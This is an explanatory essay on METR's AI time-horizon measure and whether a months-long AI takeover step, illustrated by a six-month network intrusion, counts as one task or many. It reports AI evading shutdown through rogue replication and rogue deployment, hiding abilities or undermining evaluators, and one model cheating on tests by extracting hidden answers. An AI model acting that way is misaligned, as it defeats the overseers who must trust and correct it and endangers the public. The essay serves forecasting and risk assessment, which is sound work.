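# Whether a Months-Long AI Catastrophe Scenario Counts as One Task or Many Short Ones

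## What an AI time horizon measures and what a scenario step is

An AI time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The length is the working time a skilled person needs for the same task. If an agent succeeds half the time at software tasks that take an expert two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. An agent is a language model in a program that gives it tools and lets it take many actions in a row. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, published the measure in March 2025.

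People who forecast AI catastrophes divide a scenario, such as one in which AI systems seize power from humans, into stages. They estimate how much skilled human work each stage would need and compare that amount with the time horizon of present agents. Each stage assessed this way is a scenario step.

Comparing a scenario step with an AI's time horizon is easy when the step would take a person an afternoon, but harder when it would take months, because the tasks used to measure the horizon mostly take minutes or hours. A forecaster can treat all the human time in the step as the length of one task (the single-task count), or treat the step as a series of short tasks and compare each one with the horizon separately (the chain count). The chain count relies on checkpoints between the short tasks, where the agent or its operator checks the result and saves it, and repeats the task if it failed.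 Which count is more reasonable depends a good deal on what METR measures and what it means by "a task".

### How METR computes a time horizon

The original measurement, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. For example, picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules that must be worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making slow financial software run thirty times faster takes a working day.

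These lengths come mostly from timing people at work. METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and gave them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, explained in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that some people take far longer than others, and METR did not want the slowest to dominate the estimate.

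The calculation excludes people who failed, and on the longer tasks nearly half of the attempts failed. A failed eight-hour attempt is arguably evidence that the task takes more than eight hours, but METR responds that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data and found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

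Each agent then attempts the same tasks, with about eight runs per task in the original paper and six in the procedure on METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR scores every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a competent human achieved.

The last step is to fit a curve. Kwa and colleagues assume that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the logarithm of human time rises. Their formula can be rearranged to read:

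p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any value of β. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h / t)^β.

To illustrate the fit, suppose an agent tries each of twelve tasks six times. There are three tasks at each of four lengths, so each length has 18 runs.

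| Human time per task | Successful runs out of 18 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 11% | 1 to 8 |

The agent's odds of success are 2 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 2 at four hours. The odds fall by a factor of four every time the task gets four times longer, so β is 1. They are even at two hours, which is halfway between one and four hours on a logarithmic scale. This is the agent's 50% time horizon, although no task in the set takes two hours. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, where the odds are 4 to 1. This fourfold gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

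An agent with a 50% success rate at a given task length may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters when tasks are strung together, because retrying helps with the mixed third but not with the tasks the agent always fails.

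The smooth curve is also a simplification. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 therefore took much less improvement in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

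### What counts as one task

METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained piece of work that cannot be trivially split into parts for people to do separately. Its results page gives two examples of work that does not count as one long task. The first is a list of 1,000 mathematics problems that take an hour each. One person would need 1,000 hours to finish the list, but METR treats it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could each solve one problem without knowing what the others were doing. The second is searching a text of ten million words for a few hidden items, which can be split up in the same way.

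The other example is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to somebody who knows what has already been tried. Handing the tenth hour of that work to a newcomer saves little time, since the newcomer must first learn what happened in the previous nine. METR treats this as the typical case of a long task. In a note on common misreadings of the time horizon, METR describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace half the time. On this view, a task is long because its work has to happen in order. Rein offers a similar intuition in the interview, but warns that it is hard to pin down. He suggests that the time a competent person needs is a stand-in for the number of actions the task requires, separate from how much expertise each action takes.

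METR's definition settles the two extremes but leaves many cases between them unsettled. Pieces of work can depend on each other and still be easy to separate. For example, a building's walls cannot go up before the foundation has set, but the crew that builds them can work from a drawing and an inspection report without having poured the foundation. Such work fails METR's test for trivial splitting because the pieces are not independent and cannot all be done at once. Different people could still do the pieces one after another, with a short handover between them. Neither METR's mathematics list nor its debugging session covers this case. Much of the work in a months-long scenario step plausibly falls into this category, which is why two forecasters can both accept METR's definition and still count the same step differently.

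A more useful measure for such work is the length of its longest indivisible part, one that nobody can split and hand to someone else without serious loss. That length is one hour for the mathematics list and may be the whole job for the debugging session.

### Human time, calendar time and running time

A long piece of work can be timed in three ways. Human time is the number of working hours a skilled person needs, and it is the only one of the three used to calculate a time horizon. Calendar time is how long the work takes from start to finish, including nights, weekends and waiting. Running time is how long the AI spends on the work.

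METR says that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone before it breaks down, as readers often assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, where a person would write, test and rewrite it. An agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour, and the task would still count as two hours long.

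With scenario steps, the easier mistake is to confuse human working time with calendar time. Kwa and colleagues convert a month into about 167 working hours, because people cannot work around the clock, which makes a work-year about 2,000 hours. They chose the month as a milestone for two reasons. First, the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would exceed human performance at work such as founding companies or making scientific discoveries. Second, a new employee finishes settling in and starts to be useful after roughly a month, so an agent with a one-month horizon might pick up the background to a job as an employee does.

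A forecaster can infer little about how much work an operation took from the fact that it lasted six months. One person working on it full time would put in about 1,000 hours. If the same person spent only an hour on it each working day, the total would be about 130 hours, which is less than one work-month. A full-time team of five would put in about 5,000 hours, but some of them would work in parallel, so the longest sequence of steps that depend on one another could take much less time than that total. An AI working day and night at human speed would finish a work-month in just under a week, but it could not shorten the time spent waiting for somebody else to act.

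METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to the material. When Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems, and AI agents' performance matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A forecaster who asks a veteran how long a scenario step would take in a familiar setting may therefore get an estimate several times too small to compare with METR's horizons. The forecaster should instead ask how long the step would take someone who has the relevant skills but is new to the setting.

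### Where measurement stands in November 2026

The first results, in 2025, gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes and showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Horizons have since become much longer and are doubling much faster, and METR has had to keep changing its set of tasks to measure them.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new set, compared with 165 on the old one, because the time-horizon estimates for older models fell while those for newer models rose.

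Even the larger set soon ran short of tasks that the best models failed. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because locating the midpoint of the fitted curve requires failures as well as successes, and the set had few very long tasks that the model might fail. The results also became more sensitive to the details of the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May the results page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

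METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. On the earlier set, horizons had doubled about every four months. The new set also contains open-ended work, where the results are weaker. In one such task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers judged none of them useful. There is a separate dispute about how far a horizon measured on checkable software tasks applies to other kinds of work.

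The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. When ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis handles human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. For Claude Opus 4.6, with its horizon of 12 hours, that gives a range from about 5 to 28 hours, and even the upper end is well short of one work-month.

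### A months-long intrusion

Takeover scenarios often include a stage in which an AI breaks into a computer network it needs, stays there undetected for months, and then uses what it has gained. An intrusion like this is a good test of whether to count a scenario as one task or many short ones, because it is long in calendar time and has recognisable phases, but what happens later may depend on what happened earlier.

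Suppose the intrusion lasts six months and would occupy one skilled person, new to the target network, full-time. Its human time is then about 1,000 hours, or half a work-year. Suppose also that 100 of those hours go to reconnaissance, 100 to first entry, 200 to securing lasting access, 400 to spreading through the network and 200 to the final objective. These round numbers are illustrative, and a team or a part-time operator would change them as described above.

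If the 1,000-hour intrusion counts as one task, it is about 83 times as long as the 12-hour horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in March. A forecaster would then estimate when AI horizons will reach 1,000 hours by counting the doublings needed. But if the intrusion counts as a hundred 10-hour tasks, with a checkpoint after each, every task is already shorter than that model's horizon.

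## The case for counting a long scenario step as one task

In November 2025 Nikola Jurkovic, one of the researchers behind METR's original time-horizon paper, published an argument that depends on counting a long scenario step as one task. He asked how large a breakthrough it would take for AI to become dangerous within six months. By dangerous he meant able to cause, acting on its own, a catastrophe at least as bad as the deaths of 100 million people. He left out misuse, such as a group using AI to build a biological weapon.

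### From a year of labour to a five-year gap

The argument has five steps:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to be very good at working as an agent. METR's time horizon is the best measure of that ability.
2. Causing a catastrophe would probably take decades or even centuries of skilled human labour. One work-year, about 2,000 hours, is a cautious lower bound.
3. An AI system therefore needs a time horizon of at least 2,000 hours.
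4. The best systems at the time had horizons of about two hours, a thousandth of that.
5. Horizons were doubling roughly every half-year. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or five years.

Closing the gap in six months would have required progress to be ten times faster, with a doubling every two or three weeks. Jurkovic looked for past breakthroughs of that size. He estimated that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, was worth about 9 to 15 months of ordinary progress. The first large models built on it appeared two years after it was published. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was worth at least five years of progress and perhaps decades, but only in one narrow field. A jump like that in programming might automate AI research, which could then produce further breakthroughs. Jurkovic put the chance of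 such automation within six months below 3%, and expected progress to speed up gradually even if it happened. He put the overall chance of a one-year horizon within six months under 2%, then raised it to about 3% to allow for things he had not thought of.

He thought that converting time horizons into dangerous capability might be fundamentally flawed. Horizons might also grow faster than exponentially, for instance if an AI that had mastered one-week tasks could suddenly do one-year tasks. He found his own figure for the transformer suspiciously low. He thought an AI company would probably notice a tenfold jump before a thousandfold one, but that a capable enough system might hide its abilities or undermine the people checking them.

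The six-month forecast was right, since no measured horizon had come near 2,000 hours by May 2026. The five-year figure now looks too long. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about 74 times short of 2,000 hours, whereas doubling every six months would have left horizons 250 times short. The comparison is rough because the two-hour and 27-hour figures come from different task sets, but the gap has clearly been shrinking faster than Jurkovic assumed.

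### METR's one-month milestone

METR itself has considered a much lower threshold. Kwa and colleagues chose their one-month (167-hour) milestone because of both its economic value and its potential danger. They could not rule out that a system able to do one-month tasks, even with 50% reliability, would transform society and might be capable of catastrophic harm. Their examples of dangerous actions include autonomously developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and self-replicating outside human control. Their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, though the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 pointed to 2027 or even late 2026.

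A work-month is a twelfth of Jurkovic's work-year. At one doubling every half-year, the two thresholds are nearly two years apart.

METR's milestone also rests on different reasoning from the single-task count. The two reasons behind it, Ngo's claim and the comparison with new employees, concern the kind of worker such an AI would be, and neither depends on how much labour a catastrophe takes. An AI that can learn an unfamiliar job in a month and then contribute could join an operation of any size, alongside other copies of itself, much as a new employee joins a company whose projects have been running for years. A forecaster can therefore accept METR's milestone and still reject the single-task count.

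Kwa and colleagues also make a weaker claim than Jurkovic. They say a one-month horizon might be enough for catastrophic harm, while he says an AI would need at least a one-year horizon. They add that their forecast concerns software and research tasks, and that a one-month horizon on those tasks is not the same as a general ability to do a month's work.

### How METR tied horizons to risk in 2025

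Also in November 2025, METR used time horizons to judge whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or models developed from it over the next six months, could pose a catastrophic risk. It looked at two developments that it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. The first is AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The second is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of humans, keep them and evade shutdown. METR reasoned that if AI systems can do neither, the risk of takeover is probably low, though other routes to takeover may exist.

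METR measured the model's horizon at two hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to five hours and 50 minutes. It then estimated how long the horizons of OpenAI's models could become in six months if the trend held. METR resampled its data many times, each time drawing a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a starting horizon for the current one. It moved the starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before the release. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections, which was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed most other ways of extrapolating the trend would also give horizons below 20 hours.

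It judged even 20 hours too low for either precursor. Agents at that level would probably fail more than half the time at projects that take an expert programmer longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game just from playing it. Their 80% horizon would be about five hours. METR had also given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version two projects of more than 20 hours, a stargazing planner and a text adventure game. Across both versions, all five attempts at each project failed.

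Benchmarks also tended to overstate the agents' abilities. METR noted that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It added that an agent attempting rogue replication would have opponents, such as police and fraud investigators. METR expected such an agent to need significant robustness and reliability in operations much more complex than those in METR's tests.

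This argument avoids the weakest part of Jurkovic's. METR relied on how often agents failed at day-long work and how much worse they did outside the benchmark, rather than adding up the labour in rogue replication and requiring a horizon of the same length. But METR gave no horizon at which rogue replication would become feasible, so the argument can't be used to assess models with horizons above 20 hours.

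### After horizons passed 20 hours

Models reached that range within about a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, already close to METR's worst case for April, although that projection was for OpenAI's models. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20. The horizon reported in November was 27 hours, which exceeded both.

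OpenAI's own models are harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

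METR's projection covered only the six months to spring 2026, so a 27-hour horizon in November does not refute it. But the reassurance METR drew from that projection does not extend to current models, and METR has not set a higher threshold in its place. It now bases its risk judgements on other evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it used other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors and would not fully automate AI research.

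METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. All four companies cooperated. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected the robustness they could achieve to rise substantially within months.

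METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three subjects to investigate at each company: whether its models are misaligned, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. It does not list a time-horizon threshold. METR has begun to study the speed-up directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, well short of the tenfold speed-up for researchers that METR had treated as a precursor in 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

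METR still treats starting a rogue operation as much easier than keeping one going while people try to stop it, as it did in the 2025 assessment. That difference is a good reason to take the single-task count seriously, even if Jurkovic's numbers are wrong.

### Why a long operation might not come apart

The six-month intrusion, with its 1,000 hours of human time, raises the same problem as METR's debugging example, over a much longer period. Counting it as a chain of short tasks relies on checkpoints, but operators can only check for problems they know to look for. They can confirm that the access secured in the third stage works today, but not that it will be what the final stage needs three months later. If it turns out to be the wrong access, the operator has to return to a choice made hundreds of hours earlier and work out which later choices depended on it. A newcomer with a record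 of everything done so far would know what the first operator chose, but perhaps not which alternatives the operator had rejected, or why.

Defenders looking for an intruder make the problem worse because they can undo finished work, whereas even a half-finished program stays as its author left it. They also learn from what they find. A failed attempt may alert them, and then the operator loses more than the ten hours spent on it and may not get a second try. Defenders can also make several pieces worthless at once, even if each piece passed its own check.

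METR's tests contain little of this. Of the 170 original tasks, Kwa and colleagues mention five that involve writing code to withstand an adversary. They say their tasks mostly lack features that realistic tasks often have, including changing environments, other agents and high reliability requirements. They also found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But performance on the messier tasks was improving at a similar rate, so messiness may only delay the point at which agents can handle such work.

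Somebody also has to divide the work into short tasks. In METR's tests the designers do this. In an intrusion that no human is directing, the AI would have to choose the hundred short tasks itself and revise the list whenever the defenders did something unexpected. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, one of the original paper's main authors asks what a three-year horizon would mean (METR, 2026). It could mean that the AI can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the project entirely alone. METR has no tasks in which an agent works back and forth with a person, so its data cannot show which meaning is right. An AI acting against its operators' wishes would have no human manager to consult, so only the more demanding meaning would apply to it.

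Some evidence suggests that agents are weaker at deciding what to do than at doing it. The failure of every AI-designed evaluation in METR's November tests fits this, as does Newsroom America's point that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is harder to use where success is slow to confirm. A plan for a six-month operation could take months to confirm. Older evidence also supports the claim. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that the model had given up too early in 16 of them and had planned badly or chosen the wrong tools in another six. But o1 is a 2024 model, and newer ones may fail for different reasons.

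### Whether a year of labour requires a one-year horizon

These considerations make it plausible that some part of a long operation cannot be split. That is not enough to support Jurkovic's argument, which infers the horizon an AI would need directly from the total labour in a catastrophe. The total sets an upper limit on the length of the longest indivisible part but no lower limit, as METR's list of one-hour mathematics problems shows. Critics who replied to Jurkovic made this objection using the term "irreducible time horizon".

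Raising the estimate of total labour does not strengthen the case for counting a long step as one task. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, and a century of labour is 200,000. If a catastrophe takes centuries of skilled work, no single person could do it as one task, and any human group that did it would have to divide the work among its members. So the larger the total, the more certain it is that the work can be divided somehow. Counting a step as one task is most plausible for something like the 1,000-hour intrusion, which one person could carry out from start to finish.

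A better version of the argument would look for the longest part of the operation. The most promising candidate is coordinating the plan, which in a human team is the leader's job. That job lasts as long as the operation but takes far fewer hours. If the leader of the six-month intrusion spends an hour on it each working day, it takes about 130 hours in total. That is about five times the 27-hour horizon of the best public models, whereas the whole intrusion is 37 times that horizon. The hour a day is a guess, and a large or fast-moving operation might need a full-time leader. Still, the example shows how much of the apparent safety margin can come from counting hours that other workers, or other copies of the AI, could have put in.

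The 2,000-hour threshold also assumes that an AI needs a 50% chance of success. On METR's fitted curve, with the slope used in the earlier illustration (β = 1), an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 2,000-hour task about 1.3% of the time. That could be enough if many copies can try and failure has no consequences for them. But if one failure would expose the whole operation, a cautious AI would want far better odds than 50%. METR notes that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the same curve, 98% reliability at a 2,000-hour task requires a 50% horizon of 98,000 hours. Nobody has tested the curve anywhere near these lengths, so neither figure is a forecast. Still, a 2,000-hour horizon could be much more or much less than an AI needs, depending on what happens when it fails.

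Counting a scenario step as one task does help show when an AI might be able to complete it. If an AI's horizon were as long as the step, and its measured skill carried over from software tasks to that step, it would have about an even chance of completing the step however the work was divided. But Jurkovic wanted to show that AI systems with shorter horizons are safe, which would require evidence about the longest part that can't be divided. For the intrusion, he would have to show that a skilled newcomer with good notes could not take over at hour 500 without losing most of what the first 500 hours had gained.

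## The case for counting it as many short tasks

One critic who replied to Jurkovic agreed that a large AI catastrophe within six months was less than 5% likely. But the critic pointed out that AI systems can already do jobs that would take people far more than a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction.

At 1,000 finished words an hour, writing a billion words would take a person a million hours, or 500 work-years. But if the words make up 200,000 short stories, each takes about five hours, and its writer doesn't need to have read the others. If they make up 10,000 novels, each takes about 100 hours. One continuous saga, whose ending depends on its beginning, might contain a much longer part that can't be divided. All three projects take the same total labour, but the writer needs a different time horizon for each.

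### How long the longest part might be

The commenter agreed that a catastrophe would take more than a year of labour, but doubted that any part of it would need a year-long horizon, or that indivisible year-long tasks exist at all. The commenter guessed that once AIs had reliable one-month horizons, task length would limit them no more than it limits people. The commenter thought it possible but unlikely that a one-week horizon would be enough.

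The commenter's test case was a set of coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure around the world, which could plausibly kill 100 million people. The commenter named four obstacles for the AI systems of late 2025:

- programming skill
- making a passable plan and following it without blundering into failure
- getting enough computing power that nobody monitors
- alignment, since a model with the aims its developers intended would not take part

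Planning seemed to depend most on time horizon, but the commenter would not have been very surprised if a model capable of the attacks were still unreliable at one-day AI research tasks. The best public models have since passed that level of reliability. With a 27-hour horizon, they complete day-long tasks more often than not, at least when the answers can be checked. If the commenter's guess was right, time horizon may no longer be what prevents such an attack, and safety depends on the other obstacles. The commenter considered this particular scenario very unlikely in the near term.

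The one-month guess depends heavily on what "reliable" means. On METR's fitted curve, again with β = 1, an AI needs a 50% horizon of about 1,500 hours to succeed at one-month tasks 90% of the time, and an AI with Jurkovic's 2,000-hour horizon would succeed 92% of the time. A reliable one-month horizon and a 50% one-year horizon may therefore describe nearly the same AI. The disagreement is over whether a much less capable AI could already cause a catastrophe. The commenter also meant an AI's true horizon, which may differ from the one METR measures.

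### Whether very long tasks need extra skills

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already given a reason to expect task length to stop mattering, in comments on METR's original results in 2025. If an AI can do tasks up to some length but no longer, he argued, it must lack a skill that matters only for the longer ones. People have a finite number of skills that AI lacks. He expected many of them to matter even for short tasks, fewer to matter only for longer ones, and none to matter only beyond a few years. For example, going from six minutes' work to an hour's takes many additional skills, but going from one day's work to ten days' takes few.

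If AI acquires the missing skills at a steady rate, each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. Kokotajlo suggested 10% less. If the first doubling takes D months, the next takes 0.9D and the one after that 0.81D. Any number of doublings takes less than D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D months in total. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon would pass every finite length within 40 months.

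Other commenters questioned the assumptions. Trinley Goldenberg replied that skills improve by degrees, so an AI might get steadily better at all of them without ever reaching a point where it has the full set. Kokotajlo agreed that gradual improvement was most likely but thought his conclusion still held. Another reader asked why AI should keep learning at a steady rate when data for the higher-level skills are much scarcer. Thomas Kwa, the METR paper's first author, basically agreed with Kokotajlo but thought the argument too speculative for the paper, because nobody could say how much each doubling would speed up. METR's January note also points out the lack of data, and adds that changing this one assumption in the AI Futures timelines model can shift the arrival of the first AI that automates coding to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

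Time horizons have doubled faster since 2024, as Kokotajlo expected, but heavier spending or AI's help with research could also explain that. Fithian found a range of task lengths over which difficulty is nearly constant, but this doesn't support Kokotajlo's argument, which predicts such a range among the longest tasks, because it lies below 30 minutes. METR's tasks are too short to show whether tasks stop requiring more skills that AI lacks once they last weeks or months.

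Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require long tasks to be divisible. An AI with every relevant skill could carry out the 1,000-hour intrusion as a single task. The argument supports counting the intrusion as a chain of short tasks only indirectly, by suggesting that beyond some length, extra hours add more work but no new kind of difficulty.

### AGI defined by task duration

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) claims that very long projects can be broken into shorter tasks. Ngo measures progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the time people need for a task. A "t-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-hour AGI would beat them at exams and at most tasks in office jobs. A one-day AGI would beat them at tasks such as negotiating business deals and developing new apps, and a one-month AGI at tasks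 such as founding a startup and supervising large projects. The t-AGI standard is much harder to meet than METR's 50% horizon.

Ngo's scale stops at one year because a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. He accepts that some projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, take much longer. But he says they can almost always be divided into subtasks that people can do without the full picture, though having it often helps.

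Fermat's Last Theorem is an awkward example for him. Mathematicians as a group did divide the work, since Andrew Wiles built on a lot of earlier mathematics, but Wiles's own share took about seven years. Readers of Ngo's post suggested other parts that might be long and indivisible, including learning a profession such as surgery. The surgery example matters less for a scenario step that relies on existing skills, because a model acquires most of its expertise in training, before it starts the task.

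Another reader had spent a month or two working out the design principles of a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end, the reader could immediately say how a weaker laser would affect every aspect of the device's performance and suggest ways to compensate. Nothing on the internet closely resembled the device, so the reader had to build this understanding from scratch. Ngo replied that under his framework this would be a one-month task, requiring a one-month AGI. Such work is hard to divide because its main product is one person's understanding. A newcomer could read the design notes but would still have to learn how the pieces fit together.

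The one-month figure appears in Ngo's account, METR's milestone and the reply to Jurkovic, but the three estimates are not independent. METR drew on Ngo, and the commenter was responding to an argument built on METR's measure.

### Passing work from one person to the next

Ngo also defines a version of his measure for groups, in which a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. A work-year of labour could be one person working for a year, 12 people for a month or 50 people for a week. Which of these is possible depends on the job, but human organisations already divide a great many jobs among people. Nobody at an aircraft manufacturer, for example, knows everything about the aircraft. Engineers work from specifications, leave drawings and test records for others, and can quit without ending the project. METR notes that most of the months-long tasks that people perform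 require collaboration.

But engineers usually stay for months or years, and they can ask a colleague what a drawing means. Organisations show that no single person has to understand the whole project, but not that someone can be useful after only ten hours on it.

A commenter proposed a stricter test in a 2026 discussion of AI software projects. The test is to find the smallest T for which an unlimited supply of people could finish the project if each worked on it for at most T hours. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested capping the total labour at about 100 times what the job normally needs, since unlimited labour would make the test meaningless.

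The cost of dividing the work this way depends on how long each newcomer takes to catch up. If catching up takes c hours, a shift of T hours adds T − c hours of progress. A job that one person could do in W hours then takes W × T / (T − c) hours in total. For the 1,000-hour intrusion in ten-hour shifts, that gives:

| Time each newcomer needs to catch up | Workers needed | Total labour |
|---|---|---|
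| 2 hours | 125 | 1,250 hours |
| 5 hours | 200 | 2,000 hours |
| 9 hours | 1,000 | 10,000 hours |
| 9 hours 54 minutes | 10,000 | 100,000 hours |
| 10 hours or more | Never finished | No limit |

With Greenblatt's cap, the shortest workable shift is only about 1% longer than the time a newcomer needs to catch up.

That time may grow as the project goes on. Suppose each hour of finished work adds one minute of reading for every later worker. Workers on ten-hour shifts would stop making progress at hour 600, halfway through the stage of spreading across the network, because a new worker would spend the entire shift reading. Shifts of 17 hours would be just long enough to finish the project, though the last workers would spend almost all their time reading. In METR's debugging example, the shift would have to be about as long as the job.

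The contractors whom Kwa and colleagues compared with regular maintainers took 5 to 18 times as long, which suggests how much missing context can slow work down. An employer would rarely accept such a slowdown, but it is well within Greenblatt's cap, and an AI's operator might accept it if extra copies were cheap. Adding people to a software project can even delay it, because others have to brief them and wait for their work. AI agents may lose less time this way. Greenblatt thinks they are already extremely good, compared with people, at taking in a complicated situation if someone has written it down reasonably clearly.

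### Tasks that divide with effort

Even the tasks that METR counts as single units may be divisible with some effort. One critic of its benchmark described a supposed 16-hour task as basically two eight-hour tasks stapled together. Suppose a 27-hour task similarly consists of nine three-hour pieces. A model that completes it half the time has shown that it can get through nine connected pieces, but not that it can do 27 hours of indivisible work. If such tasks are typical, a forecaster who compares an indivisible ten-hour part of the intrusion with the model's 27-hour horizon could overestimate the model.

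It is also puzzling that agents fail at such tasks at all. A reader of Redwood Research's blog argued that once models can handle tasks T hours long, an orchestrator (a program or agent that assigns work to other agents) should be able to cut a project of any length into T-hour pieces. The horizon for well-specified tasks would then jump. The reader tentatively guessed that most tasks could be cut into eight-hour pieces. The best models passed eight hours early in 2026, and METR's measured horizons have kept growing quickly since then, but they have not jumped in this way.

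Something close to that jump has happened on software that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes Greenblatt's attempts to have agents complete two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One resulting program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. For tasks of this kind that need few new ideas, Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% horizon in March 2026 between a month and several years, about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks.

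The agents could work for so long because they could write tests and keep improving the program against them. A bad decision rarely ruined the project, since a later test would expose it. The commenter who proposed the shift test thought this success came largely from how easily the work divides. A person with a few days to spare could pick one failing test, fix the fault without breaking anything else, and leave the rest to the next person. The commenter suggested that the horizon might be only a few days or a week by the shift test, and Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely. A project can therefore take years of total labour even if no part of it takes longer than a few days, as the commenter under Jurkovic's post had argued.

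Greenblatt's agents did much worse on an AI research task where people had already found most of the easy improvements, making between a few days' and just over a week's progress. Although they had a way to measure success, they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

Much everyday work is also hard to separate from its context. The research organisation Epoch AI gives this as one of three main reasons why many tasks that take an hour or even ten minutes have not been automated. For example, people still write emails, though most take less than an hour. An email may depend on years of dealings with its reader, so a short task can have a long catch-up time.

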